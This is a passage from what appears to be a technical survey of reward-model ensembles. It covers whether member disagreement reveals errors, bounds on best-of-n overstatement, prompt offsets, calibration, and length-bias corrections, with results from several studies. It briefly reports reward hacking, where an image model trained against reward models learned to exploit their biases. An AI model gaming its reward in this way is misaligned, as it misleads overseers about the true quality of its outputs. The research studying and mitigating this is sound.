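The check may itself have errors. Suppose a judge measures true quality with an independent error of variance τ². If we estimate each member's error by subtracting the judge's score from the member's score, the judge's error enters every estimate equally and looks just like an error the members share. This raises the estimated variance of the mean's error by τ² but does not change disagreement. Afrin and Shihab simulated this for four members with a correlation of 0.5. The true variance was 0.625, but the estimate was 1.626 when the judge's error variance was 1.

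Researchers can remove this bias by using two judges with independent errors. For each response, they estimate the mean's error once with each judge and multiply the two estimates, then average the products over many responses. The judges' errors cancel on average, and the result in the simulation was 0.623. Two closely related language models would probably not work, because their errors are likely to be correlated. Afrin and Shihab consider an exact verifier paired with a held-out judge more credible.

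Even with good judges, a guarantee takes a lot of data. Afrin and Shihab derive an upper limit on the variance of the mean's error that holds with high probability. But with 80 pairs of responses, the allowance for sampling error was 0.61, while a typical estimate was 0.017. They calculate that reducing the allowance to the size of the estimate would take about 100,000 pairs.

### How search amplifies the mean's error

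Best-of-n tends to pick responses that the mean overrates, whether the error is shared or individual. Afrin and Shihab bound the expected overstatement, which is the amount by which the chosen response's mean score exceeds its true quality. For K candidates, it is at most

average prompt offset + √(2v log K),

where log is the natural logarithm and v is, for Gaussian errors, the variance of the mean's error from the table above.

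The derivation bounds the chosen response's error by the largest error among the K candidates. For any positive number λ, e^(λ × largest error) is at most the sum of e^(λ × error) over all candidates. The bound assumes that each term in this sum has an expected value of at most e^(λ²v/2), which holds for a Gaussian error with mean zero and variance v. Taking logarithms then shows that the expected largest error is at most (log K)/λ + λv/2. This is smallest when λ = √(2 log K / v), which gives a bound of √(2v log K).

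For K = 32, the bound is 2.63 times √v. With σ² = 1 and four members, that is 2.08 at a correlation of 0.5 and 2.53 at 0.9. Increasing the number of candidates from 32 to 1,024 raises the bound by only 41 per cent. Adding members lowers it, but at a correlation of 0.5 it would still be 1.86 with infinitely many members, because the shared error remains.

The expected loss in quality, compared with the best of the K candidates, is at most twice the square-root term. Prompt offsets do not affect this loss.

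The main assumption is that large errors are no more common than under a Gaussian distribution. Measuring the variance does not establish this, because rare but very large errors can make the true overstatement much worse than an estimate based on the measured variance. The candidates' errors do not have to be independent. The search may even use earlier scores to choose the next candidates, as long as the errors still average zero and keep the same tail limits given everything seen so far. Training a language model against the ensemble can violate that condition.

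The bound is also loose. Afrin and Shihab simulated Gaussian errors for 120 combinations of ensemble size, correlation and number of candidates. The average largest error reached at most 79 per cent of its limit, the overstatement at most 56 per cent and the loss in quality at most 12 per cent. The bound is therefore more useful for showing what drives overstatement than for predicting its size. It depends mainly on v, which includes the shared error that disagreement cannot measure.

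### When disagreement adds to the mean margin

Disagreement can still help identify wrong choices if individual errors are larger on some pairs than on others. *Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons* (Bernardino and Aparicio, 2026) analyses how much information disagreement adds to the mean prediction. The paper is about classifiers that flag fake videos for human review, but the same mathematics applies to response pairs if we read a classifier's output as a margin.

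In their model, each member's margin is the sum of a fixed amount μ, positive or negative depending on which response is better; a shared error with variance s²; and an individual error. The individual error has variance τ₀² on ordinary pairs and a larger variance τ₁² on unfamiliar ones. A wide spread suggests that a pair is unfamiliar, so at any given mean margin the choice is more likely to be wrong when the spread is wide. If τ₀² and τ₁² were equal, the spread would add no information, and the size of the mean margin alone would give the best ranking of pairs by their chance of error.

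The extra information shrinks as the ensemble grows. Bernardino and Aparicio prove that, at a given mean margin, the error probability on unfamiliar pairs exceeds that on ordinary pairs by at most

0.23 × (τ₁² − τ₀²) / (M × s²),

where M is the number of members. With s = 0.5, τ₀ = 0.3 and τ₁ = 0.9, this limit is 13 percentage points for 5 members and 1.3 for 50. A larger ensemble makes it easier to tell which pairs are unfamiliar, but averaging also removes more of the individual errors that made those pairs riskier.

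They also simulated a team that can review only 10 per cent of cases, using ensembles of 3 to 50 members. Ranking cases by disagreement alone caught 13 to 65 percentage points fewer of the errors than ranking them by the entropy of the mean probability, which is highest when that probability is 0.5. A score derived from the model itself, using both the mean and the spread, gained at most 3.7 points over entropy. One reason for the small gain is that the entropy of the mean probability already includes disagreement. It equals the average entropy of the members' own probabilities plus the measure of disagreement used in the simulation. Ranking by disagreement alone ignores the average entropy, so it misses close calls on which the members agree.

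These results assume that the shared error is equally large on ordinary and unfamiliar pairs. If the shared error also grows on unfamiliar pairs, wide disagreement would be an indirect sign of it, although disagreement still could not measure it. This sign would remain useful in a large ensemble, because averaging does not remove shared error. Whether the two kinds of error grow together is an empirical question.

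A fair test of whether disagreement reveals errors has to compare pairs with similar mean margins. On held-out pairs, Formenti and colleagues found that the average variance of five members' probabilities was 0.010 where the ensemble's choice differed from a synthetic oracle's and 0.006 where it matched. Such a gap could arise even if the spread of margins had nothing to do with errors. Because the sigmoid is steepest in the middle, the same small spread in margins produces nearly eight times as much probability variance at a mean probability of 0.5 as at 0.9, and wrong choices are also more common near 0.5.

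### Prompt offsets and three remedies

Prompt offsets can make members appear to disagree when they do not. Afrin and Shihab show that expected response-level disagreement equals the disagreement from individual errors plus the variance of the members' offsets. Suppose the four members with a correlation of 0.9 have offsets of −1, 0, 0 and 1 on some prompt. The offsets have a variance of 0.5, so expected disagreement rises from 0.075 to 0.575, and almost all of it comes from the offsets.

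The offsets add the same amount to the expected disagreement of every response to the prompt, but they can still change which response has more disagreement. A member with a high offset gives scores further from the other members' scores on responses it overrates and closer to them on responses it underrates. This is why adding 2 to member 3's scores in the previous section changed which response the variance penalty selected.

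One remedy is to centre the scores during training with the loss term of Eisenstein and colleagues. *RewardUQ* describes centring as a crucial step that practitioners often overlook. But the term has a small weight and acts only on the training prompts, so offsets may still differ on unfamiliar prompts.

Centring also makes scores less useful for comparing responses to different prompts, for example when filtering a dataset, because pulling the scores for every prompt towards zero removes any information about which prompts received better responses. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) tested a similar correction that needs no retraining. For each of six open reward models, they subtracted from each score the model's average score for twelve separately sampled reference responses to the same prompt. They then kept the top 30 per cent of responses across all prompts. The ranking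 within each prompt was unchanged, but the average helpfulness of the kept responses, on a scale from 0 to 4, fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points.

The same subtraction could help measure disagreement. Doing it separately for each member would remove most of that member's offset. This would work even with only two candidates, because the reference responses are separate from them, so the two candidates' variances need not become equal. A system could use the centred scores to measure disagreement and keep the original mean for comparisons across prompts. Every member would have to score the reference responses too.

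Another remedy is to use margins, in which the offsets cancel exactly. If a member's errors on the two responses are independent, the expected variance of the margins is twice what the response-level disagreement would be without offsets, or 0.15 in the example above. This requires nothing extra, but pair-level disagreement cannot help choose between the two responses.

Xu and colleagues avoid offsets by training a model on pairs of responses. It takes the prompt and both responses as input and returns a single number, which serves as a margin. Because the model never scores a response on its own, the training data determine the right output for the kinds of pairs they cover. A single model can then estimate epistemic uncertainty from a pair's distance to the training data.

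Their method divides the margin by a number that is at least 1 and grows with this uncertainty, so each pair in effect gets its own temperature. The division never reverses the model's choice, but unlike ordinary temperature scaling, it can change which pairs have the lowest confidence. The drawback is that comparing each of 32 candidates with every other takes 496 passes, while a reward model can score them all in 32. The output can also depend on which response comes first, so Xu and colleagues train on both orders.

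All three remedies remove offsets but not shared errors. If every member overrates A by some amount, every margin of A over B is too high by that amount. A model trained on pairs can learn the same bias from the same labels.

### When disagreement equals the error rate

Disagreement does give the error rate without any labels if the ensemble's votes are calibrated. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) prove that, under this condition, the share of inputs on which two networks disagree equals, on average, the share that one of them gets wrong. They also trained pairs of image classifiers that differed only in their random seed, and found that the two shares were close.

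For reward models, each member votes for the response it scores higher. Imagine all the members that training could produce with different seeds, and let p be the share that would vote for the first response in a pair. The votes are calibrated if, among all pairs with a given p, the first response is in fact the preferred one in a share p of them. For those pairs:

- Two randomly drawn members disagree if one votes for the first response and the other for the second. The probability is p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p).
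- A randomly drawn member can be wrong in two ways. In a share p of the pairs the first response is preferred, and the member votes for the second with probability 1 − p. In the remaining share 1 − p the second is preferred, and the member votes for the first with probability p. The total is again 2p(1 − p).

The two are equal at every value of p, so they are also equal on average over all pairs.

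If members vote 4 to 1 on average, p is 0.8. When the votes are calibrated, the disagreement rate and a single member's error rate are both 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. The majority is wrong on 20 per cent of these pairs, so disagreement overstates the error of the ensemble's choice. If the votes are overconfident and the majority is right on only 60 per cent of the pairs, a single member's error rate rises to 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.44, but disagreement is still 0.32.

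Five votes give only a rough estimate of p, since a 4-to-1 result could easily come from a true share of 0.6. Jiang and colleagues prove that the gap between disagreement and error is at most the calibration error of the votes. For networks trained on the same images from different starting weights, the calibration error was 0.10 with 100 networks but 0.28 with 5. These networks disagreed on 30.7 per cent of the images and were wrong on 33.7 per cent. When each network was trained on different images, they disagreed on 35.4 per cent and were wrong on 34.1 per cent. Shared training data thus seems to make networks agree more often than their accuracy justifies.

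Votes are calibrated only if every unanimous choice is correct, so an error shared by all members breaks calibration. Divided opinion among people breaks it too. If 60 per cent of people prefer A and every member predicts this correctly, all members vote for A and disagreement is zero, yet 40 per cent of labels favor B. Using probabilities instead of votes solves this second problem. If each member picks A at random with its predicted probability of 0.6, two members disagree 48 per cent of the time, and each member differs from a random labeller just as often.

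But with probabilities, the result holds for any calibrated model, not just an ensemble, as Kirsch and Gal (2022) show in their reply, *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*. Jiang and colleagues' "disagreement" is then the error rate implied by the model's own probabilities. A single calibrated model that predicts 0.8 implies the same 0.32. The equality therefore gives no reason to expect more from an ensemble's disagreement than from a single calibrated model.

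Kirsch and Gal also object that the method is circular. Checking whether the votes are calibrated on new data requires labels for that data, and with those labels one can measure the error directly. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this, but suggest that one may be able to assume calibration on data similar to the training set.

To test that assumption, Kirsch and Gal trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, and tested them on new images from the same set and on CINIC-10, which adds images from another source. On both sets, calibration worsened as the researchers included images with more disagreement, and it was much worse overall on CINIC-10. They expected this because high disagreement partly reflects epistemic uncertainty, and a model's probabilities are least reliable on inputs unlike its training data. The assumption therefore tends to fail where users would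 most want to know the error rate. Even so, the error rate rose almost linearly with disagreement, which Kirsch and Gal say the calibration measures do not explain.

A similar shift affects reward models whenever best-of-n selection or training moves responses away from the labelled pairs. Disagreement may then still rank pairs by their risk of error, but the error rate it predicts can be wrong, and measuring how wrong requires new labels.

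## Experiments that correct or recalibrate scores

Experiments with single reward models show how much recalibration and bias correction can achieve without any disagreement.

### Recalibration that keeps the order

In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on users' reactions to chatbot responses instead of on labelled pairs. A language model sorted follow-up messages by how satisfied the users seemed, which gave a dataset of 186,000 responses graded from 1 to 4. The reward model's score for a response is its expected grade.

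Peng and colleagues used Platt scaling to turn margins into probabilities. It sets the confidence to sigmoid(a × margin + b), which is temperature scaling with a in place of 1/T and an added constant b. They fitted a and b on half of the "Normal" pairs in RM-Bench, a benchmark of labelled pairs, and measured calibration on the other half. The expected calibration error was 2.76 per cent, compared with 8.81 per cent for ArmoRM, an open reward model. Both halves come from the same benchmark, so the probabilities could be much less accurate on other kinds of pairs.

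They also tested having the model abstain on pairs with small margins. Dropping every pair with a margin below 0.2 left about half the pairs, and the model chose correctly on 87 per cent of those. On all the pairs, its accuracy was 77.0 per cent with 4 billion parameters and 78.4 per cent with 8 billion, so it must have been right on roughly 67 to 70 per cent of the pairs it dropped.

Abstaining raises accuracy only because the model decides fewer pairs. It changes none of the model's choices, so a system that must decide every pair still gets 77 or 78 per cent right. Tossing a coin for the dropped pairs would reduce that to about 69 per cent. A second judge that was right on 80 per cent of the dropped pairs would raise the total to about 84 per cent, but the improvement would come from that judge, not from abstaining.

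The 87 per cent doesn't depend on the Platt scaling either, because the threshold applies to the raw margin. Calibration only helps to choose a threshold for a desired accuracy. So disagreement is useful for filtering pairs only if it improves on the ranking from a single model's margins.

### Subtracting the effect of length

Many reward models favor long responses. Huang and colleagues had ten leading reward models from 2024 score responses from the same language models, which were instructed to be either detailed or concise. For eight of the ten, the instruction changed the results a lot, and these eight also did badly on pairs designed to expose a length bias. An ensemble of such models would largely share this bias, so disagreement among them would not reveal it, but correcting for length might still reduce it.

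The correction subtracts the score that a fitted curve predicts from length alone, and it requires no preference labels. To find the curve's value for one response, the method selects the responses closest to it in length and weights each one by (1 − (d/D)³)³, where d is its difference in length and D is the largest such difference among them. A response at half the maximum distance gets a weight of 0.67, and one at nine tenths gets 0.02. The method then fits a straight line to the weighted scores and takes its value at the original response's length. It repeats the fit a few times, giving less weight to scores far from the line so that outliers have little influence.

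Huang and colleagues applied this to 33 reward models on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 labelled pairs, and fitted each curve to the 5,970 responses in those pairs. The benchmark score, which averages pair accuracy over four categories, rose by an average of 2.93 points, or 3.11 when they first subtracted a fixed penalty per character. Five models got worse with the basic method and four with the penalty, by about one point at most. The average strength of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.29 to 0.02.

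RewardBench makes this kind of correction look better than it is, however, because its preferred responses tend to be short. Always choosing the shorter response is 60 per cent accurate overall and 90 per cent accurate in the difficult chat category. Huang and colleagues also tried multiplying the correction by a constant, and 1.4 worked best on average. If quality were unrelated to length in these pairs, as the method assumes, the best constant should have been about 1.

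The method gained less, an average of 1.60 points, on 46 language models whose own probabilities serve as scores. A cruder version, which averages the scores of responses within a fixed range of lengths, lowered one of these models' results from 71.5 to 49.9. Correcting for formatting, such as lists and bold text, gained 1.86 points. Correcting for length and formatting together gained 2.58 points, less than correcting for length alone, perhaps because the two are correlated.

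### Later tests of the length correction

Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, tested the same correction on two reward models, FsfairX and GRM. On RewardBench, FsfairX improved from 86.7 to 90.1 per cent, while GRM fell slightly from 89.0 to 88.7. They also used RM-Bench, which varies the style of the responses. In its Easy pairs the better response also has the more elaborate style, and in its Hard pairs the worse response does. The pair accuracies, in per cent, were:

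| Reward model | Correction | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | None | 88.4 | 75.7 | 49.8 | 71.3 |
| FsfairX | Fixed penalty per character | 82.4 | 77.1 | 59.6 | 73.0 |
| FsfairX | Fitted length curve | 59.6 | 74.1 | 80.1 | 71.3 |
| GRM | None | 86.7 | 71.5 | 45.7 | 68.0 |
| GRM | Fixed penalty per character | 84.0 | 71.6 | 51.3 | 68.9 |
| GRM | Fitted length curve | 69.5 | 70.2 | 67.0 | 68.9 |

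The fitted curve reversed the bias of FsfairX, which then did 20 points better on Hard pairs than on Easy ones. For GRM, it almost removed the bias but raised overall accuracy by less than one point. On a test where style helps and hurts equally often, the correction mostly replaces old mistakes with new ones.

The results for GRM also show how much the correction depends on the responses used to fit the curve. On RewardBench, the correction made GRM slightly more accurate where the longer response was better and slightly less accurate where the shorter one was. On RM-Bench, it pushed GRM strongly towards plainer responses.

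Test sets can also favour longer responses. In the test pairs of *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), the longer response is preferred 58 per cent of the time. A rule that always chose the shorter response would score about 42 per cent there, against 60 per cent on RewardBench. A change in accuracy after a length correction is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the test set favours longer or shorter responses.

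A more basic problem is that the curve is fitted to responses pooled across prompts, while selection compares responses to the same prompt. Suppose a reward model gives a score of 1.0 to two answers to one prompt, with 200 and 400 characters, and a score of 3.0 to two answers to another prompt, with 1,200 and 1,400 characters. The model shows no preference for length within either prompt. But a straight line fitted to the four points rises by 0.38 over 200 characters, so subtracting it makes the shorter answer win on both prompts. The difference between the two prompts' scores could be just a prompt offset.

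In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) found this kind of failure in practice. They applied the correction to five reward models, four of them recent and strong, and used the corrected scores for best-of-n. On AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended instructions, the average strength of the correlation between score and length over all responses fell from 0.316 to 0.037. Within prompts, however, all four strong models ended up favoring shorter responses, and for three of them the correlation was stronger than before the correction. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, all five models ended up favoring longer responses.

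The quality of the chosen responses did not consistently improve. On AlpacaEval, the win rate after adjusting for length fell for two reward models and rose for two others. On GSM8K, best-of-n accuracy fell by 3.6 points for one model.

Fitting the curve to margins instead of scores would keep differences between prompts from affecting it. Huang and colleagues did this in one experiment, where GPT-4 compared pairs of responses instead of scoring each one. They predicted GPT-4's margin from the difference in length and subtracted the prediction. The corrected judgments produced rankings of language models that matched human preferences about as well as those from an established length adjustment.

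### Newer corrections

Some newer reward models are biased against verbose answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave five reward models a concise correct answer, a verbose correct answer and an incorrect answer to each mathematics problem. An unbiased model should prefer each correct answer to the incorrect one equally often. An older model preferred the correct answer more often when it was verbose, but several recent models preferred it less often, probably because their developers had selected training data to discourage verbosity. A fixed length penalty would worsen the recent models' bias.

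Fein and colleagues correct the reward model's internal state instead of its score. They average the last-token state over verbose correct answers and over concise correct answers, and use the difference between the averages as a direction that represents verbosity. They then remove the state's component along this direction before the final layer computes the score. This reduced the gap between verbose and concise answers without lowering the original accuracy. In best-of-n tests by Lamparth and colleagues, who include several of the same authors, the method improved results for four of the five reward models.

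Shinoda and colleagues also change the model's internal activity. They find neurons whose activity correlates with length, number of paragraphs, exclamation marks, bold text or words shared with the prompt, and fix those neurons at their median values. This avoided the large losses on Easy pairs but changed little else. Overall accuracy on RM-Bench fell by 0.1 points for FsfairX and rose by 0.6 for GRM, and both models still got about half of the Hard pairs wrong.

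Correcting the bias during training has had partial success too. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), fine-tuning on artificial pairs designed to counter biases towards length, jargon and vagueness reduced a measure of length bias from 60.1 to 45.2 per cent. It also lowered the RewardBench score by about 0.9 per cent. Human judgments had a length bias of 33.7 per cent, so a reward model with none would not match them. The best of the training methods compared in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) still left a correlation of 0.468 between score and length on RM-Bench.

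A correlation with length can also reflect real quality. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) examines a learned score on 16,384 answers. From the shortest tenth of the answers to those at the length limit, the average score falls from 0.88 to 0.13, but the share of correct answers falls about as much, from 0.92 to 0.14. Subtracting the whole trend would remove most of what the score correctly captures. A method that uses only scores and lengths can't separate the bias from the real trend, because that requires knowing which answers are correct.

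Removing one bias can make another worse. Lamparth and colleagues trained a language model against a reward model after subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points from its scores per 100 tokens. At the highest penalty, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, but the language model's accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56 to 41 per cent and its stated confidence rose. Without the penalty, training left both accuracy and confidence at their original levels. Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no measurement on a fixed set of responses can distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one, because the outcome depends on which language model the reward model is used with.

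### Putting members on a common scale

Reward models score on different scales, which causes problems for any correction that applies the same setting to all of them. Huang and colleagues tried a fixed length penalty, which helped most reward models but did nothing for one. The penalty was also too small to matter for most of the language models whose probabilities served as scores. Differences in scale also give the members of an ensemble unequal influence.

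Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Follow-Your-Preference++*, studied ensembles for image inpainting, where a model fills in a missing part of an image. For each prompt, a reward model scored several candidate images, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones became a training pair. They compared nine reward models and an ensemble, using GPT-4 as one of the judges of the final images. These are its ratings on one of the two benchmarks:

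| Source of training pairs | BrushNet | FLUX.1 Fill |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 79.4 | 83.9 |
| PickScore | 82.7 | 84.2 |
| HPSv2 | 79.9 | 84.7 |
| Ensemble | 82.2 | 84.6 |

PickScore was the best single reward model for BrushNet, and HPSv2 was the best for FLUX.1 Fill. The ensemble came close to the best for both. HPSv2 favors bright, vivid images and PickScore tends to favor the opposite, so their errors partly cancel. The ensemble is the safer choice for a user who doesn't know in advance which reward model suits a task.

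With the simple ensemble, the image model still learned to exploit the reward models' biases, a problem known as reward hacking. Yuan and colleagues found that calibrating the reward models against each other before combining them reduced this further and made the results more robust. However, they also used a different training loss, so the improvement may not come from the common scale alone. The image reward models also had biases that pointed in opposite directions, whereas text reward models nearly all favor length, so it is unclear whether the result would hold for text.

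### Pairwise calibration

Counting votes makes the scales of the members' scores irrelevant, because each member contributes only its choice between two responses. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) uses votes to represent differences among people. An ensemble is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the weighted share of members that prefer one response matches the share of people who do. If 70 per cent of people prefer A, members with 70 per cent of the total weight should too. The calibration error is the squared difference between the two shares, averaged over pairs.

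A single member can only vote for one response, so its squared error on this pair is at least 0.3² = 0.09. Suppose instead that each of k equally weighted members copies the preferences of one randomly drawn person. The number of votes for A then follows a binomial distribution, and the expected squared error is 0.7 × 0.3 / k = 0.21/k. This is 0.105 for two members, 0.07 for three and 0.026 for eight. Whatever the true share, the expected squared error is at most 1/(4k), so some ensemble of eight members has an average squared error of at most 1/32, or about 0.031.

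The proof doesn't provide a practical way to find this ensemble. Halpern and colleagues show that finding a perfectly calibrated one is computationally hard even for a single prompt with known preference shares. They instead build the ensemble one member at a time. If the true share for A is 0.7 and the first member votes for A, the predicted share is 1 and the error is 0.7 − 1 = −0.3. Training the second member on this error pushes it towards B, and weights of 0.7 and 0.3 then reproduce the true share. Since the same weights apply to every pair, matching many different shares takes more members.

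They trained ensembles of up to eight members, all starting from the language model Llama 3 8B, on four datasets with several judgments per pair:

| Dataset | Pairs | Source of judgments | Average judgments per pair | Average share choosing the majority response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 9,413 | People | 4.0 | 63% |
| PersonalLLM | 263,256 | Reward models | 10 | 76% |
| HelpSteer2 | 21,000 | People | 3.5 | 74% |
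| Reddit TL;DR | 3,217 | People | 7.56 | 84% |

On held-out prompts from every dataset, ensembles of two to four members had lower error than any single voting model could achieve. The improvement levelled off at about six members. When the members ranked 100 responses to each of 50 prompts, their rankings differed substantially, though least on Reddit TL;DR, the smallest dataset.

The measured errors cannot reach zero, because a few judgments give only a rough estimate of the true share. With four judgments and a true share of 0.7, the observed share has an expected squared error of 0.21/4, or about 0.05, so even a perfectly calibrated ensemble would appear to have that much error.

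The comparison also uses only the single model's vote, although an ordinary reward model gives a probability too and could predict 0.7 directly. The experiment therefore doesn't show that an ensemble predicts people's preferences better than one calibrated model. Halpern and colleagues have another reason for wanting several ensemble members. They propose training a separate language model on each, so that users can get responses that reflect different views, which a single probability cannot provide.

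Disagreement in such an ensemble predicts divided opinion rather than indicating too little training data. When people are evenly divided, an even split among the members is correct. A disagreement penalty would lower the scores of responses that divide people, even if the ensemble predicted those divisions perfectly.

Pairwise calibration also doesn't ensure that best-of-n represents people's first choices. Suppose half of a population ranks three responses A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Every pair splits evenly, and nobody puts B first. Now suppose half of the reward models in an ensemble rank the responses B, A, C and the other half rank them C, A, B. Every pair still splits evenly, so the ensemble is perfectly pairwise calibrated for this population. But half of its members would select B, which nobody in the population puts first, and none would select A, which half of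 the population puts first.

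## Tests on labelled pairs: does disagreement mark wrong choices?

On labelled pairs, researchers can check directly whether an ensemble's members disagree more where its choice is wrong.

### A weak correlation on summaries

Gleave and Irving (2022) ran an early test of this kind in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, using about 93,000 human comparisons of machine-written summaries of Reddit posts. All the reward models in an ensemble started as copies of the same pretrained language model. These pretrained models had 117 million to 1.3 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Gleave and Irving gave each copy a new final layer with random weights and fine-tuned the whole network. To add variety, they trained each copy on its own random half of the comparisons and gave those comparisons double weight.

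The ensemble's average probabilities were well calibrated, especially for larger models and more training data. Gleave and Irving then tried to use the disagreement to save on labels. At each step, an algorithm drew 16 comparisons at random and revealed the human label for one of them, up to a total of 4,096. They compared four ways to pick that one:

- at random
- the pair whose average probability was closest to 0.5
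- the pair on which the members' probabilities had the highest variance
- the pair to which a randomly drawn member gave the highest score

Over five training runs, no method significantly outperformed picking pairs at random. Disagreement may have been a poor guide to error, but it is also possible that all the pairs were about equally informative, or that high variance was the wrong criterion for choosing what to label.

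To examine the disagreement by itself, Gleave and Irving trained a reward model on all the human comparisons, called it an "oracle labeller", and treated its probabilities as the truth. They drew new labels from those probabilities and trained a new ensemble on part of the data. For each test pair, they measured the ensemble's error as the Kullback-Leibler divergence between its probability and the oracle's, so that divided opinion wouldn't count as error. If both give 0.7, the error is zero, even though 30 per cent of labels would go against the ensemble's choice.

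The rank correlation between variance and error was about 0.25 with 3 members and peaked at 0.36 with 42, so disagreement explained at most 13 per cent of the variation in error (0.36 squared). Larger models did slightly better. Training members on different halves of the data made no significant difference.

Gleave and Irving suspect that the members were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model. They recommend pretraining several models separately, and also speculate that thousands of members might be enough. The second idea looks doubtful because the correlation was still low with 42 members, when most of the sampling noise had gone. For Gaussian predictions, a variance estimated from J members has a relative standard error of √(2/(J − 1)), which is 100 per cent for 3 members and 22 per cent for 42.

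### A more favorable result on instructions

In October 2026, Formenti and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion. They took prompts and responses from UltraFeedback, a collection of varied instructions answered by 17 language models. Their oracle, the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, chose the better response in each pair. They fine-tuned five ensemble members from the same 1.5-billion-parameter language model, each on about 10,000 pairs, with no prompt shared between members.

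On the 37,614 held-out pairs, the ensemble agreed with the oracle 75.7 per cent of the time. Formenti and colleagues sorted the pairs by the variance of the members' probabilities and divided them into tenths. Accuracy fell steadily from 92.0 per cent in the lowest-variance tenth to 59.4 per cent in the highest. The ensemble was still right more often than not where its members disagreed most, so reversing its choices on those pairs would have lowered its accuracy.

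They summarize the result with the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Here it equals the probability that a randomly drawn wrong choice has a higher variance than a randomly drawn correct one. Suppose two wrong choices have variances of 0.03 and 0.01, and three correct ones have 0.02, 0.005 and 0.001. The wrong choice has the higher variance in five of the six comparisons, so the AUROC is 0.83. Formenti and colleagues' ensemble had an AUROC of 0.670, on a scale where 0.5 is useless and 1 is perfect.

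This result is similar in strength to the correlation of 0.36, though it sounds much better. With an error rate of 24.3 per cent, an AUROC of 0.670 corresponds to a rank correlation of about 0.25 between the variance and whether the choice is wrong. Because each choice is simply right or wrong, even a perfect ranking would give only 0.74, so the ensemble reached about a third of that maximum. The studies measure error differently, so an exact comparison isn't possible. Still, much of the apparent conflict arises because Gleave and Irving needed a signal good enough to save labels, while Formenti and colleagues wanted one that was better than chance.

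Other differences probably matter too. UltraFeedback's prompts and responses vary more than summaries of Reddit posts, so it should contain a wider mix of easy and hard pairs. Gleave and Irving's reward models agreed with human labels on only 61 to 65 per cent of the test summaries. Formenti and colleagues trained their ensemble members on entirely separate prompts, whereas any two of Gleave and Irving's shared about half of their training pairs.

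Each team started its ensemble members from one pretrained model, so this cannot explain the difference, but it may have limited both ensembles. Formenti and colleagues' members were each right on 74.1 to 75.2 per cent of pairs, so averaging all five gained at most 1.6 points. This small gain suggests that the members made many of the same mistakes, which disagreement cannot reveal.

### Searching for pairs that split the ensemble

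Formenti and colleagues also trained two language models to search for disagreement. The Leader answers a prompt, and the Follower sees that answer and writes an alternative. Training pushes the Follower to raise the variance of the ensemble's probabilities and the Leader to lower it, while a penalty keeps both models close to their starting point. After training on 2,000 prompts, they compared the trained models with the untrained originals on new prompts. They flagged a pair of answers if its variance was high enough to fall in the top tenth of the untrained models' pairs. They asked the oracle for 11 verdicts on each of 1,600 pairs from the trained models and 1,600 from the untrained ones.

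| | Untrained models | Trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Average variance | 0.0051 | 0.0139 |
| Flagged pairs | 10.0% | 33.7% |
| Pairs on which the ensemble contradicts the oracle | 34.3% | 19.4% |
| Flagged pairs on which it contradicts the oracle, as a share of all pairs | 4.4% | 9.6% |
| The same, if more than 80% of the oracle's verdicts agree | 2.6% | 7.0% |

The trained models produced more than twice as many flagged errors per pair as the untrained models. But they produced fewer errors overall, and the flag was less reliable. The ensemble was wrong on 29.7 per cent of the trained models' flagged pairs, compared with roughly 44 per cent (4.4 out of 10.0) for the untrained models. Someone who pays for labels but can generate text cheaply might therefore find more errors per label by sampling many ordinary pairs and labelling the flagged ones.

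The untrained models' errors may matter less, though. Their two answers come from the same language model, so they are probably often close in quality, and ranking two nearly equal answers the wrong way round does little harm. Among flagged errors, the oracle clearly preferred one answer in about 73 per cent of cases for the trained models and 59 per cent for the untrained ones. Formenti and colleagues have not yet tested whether labelling the pairs the search finds would make the ensemble more accurate.

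The Leader learned only to avoid disagreement, yet the oracle preferred its answers 54.9 per cent of the time to those of a language model trained to win comparisons under a single preference model, and 50.7 per cent of the time to those of another language model trained in this way. The Follower was worse at following instructions when Formenti and colleagues trained it against a fixed Leader than when they trained it against a moving one.

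### How much of the spread concerns the pair

The tests above measure the spread of preference probabilities. Measuring the spread of scores for single responses can give very different results, as Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024) found in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*. Their ten reward models are linear heads on one frozen network, although they describe the models as independently trained. They fine-tuned the network with a single head on about 50,000 pairs, then attached nine more heads, froze everything else and trained the heads.

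They report the variance across the ten heads on the four categories of RewardBench, with scores on a scale from 1 to 20. The last column here shows what the average margin variance would be if a head's errors on the two responses were unrelated and equally large:

| Category | Score of preferred response, average variance | Margin, average variance | Margin, median variance | Margin variance if errors were unrelated |
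|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 4.22 | 2.37 | 1.38 | 8.44 |
| Chat Hard | 4.95 | 0.80 | 0.24 | 9.90 |
| Safety | 5.56 | 1.56 | 0.85 | 11.12 |
| Reasoning | 4.71 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 9.42 |

Scores vary between heads by about the same amount in all four categories, but margins vary far less, and hardly at all on reasoning. A head that scores one response high usually scores the other high too, so most of the spread in scores comes from the heads' different offsets. This is probably because training on comparisons changes a head's weights mainly in directions along which the two responses' internal states differ. In other directions, each head keeps its random starting weights, which give it its own offset.

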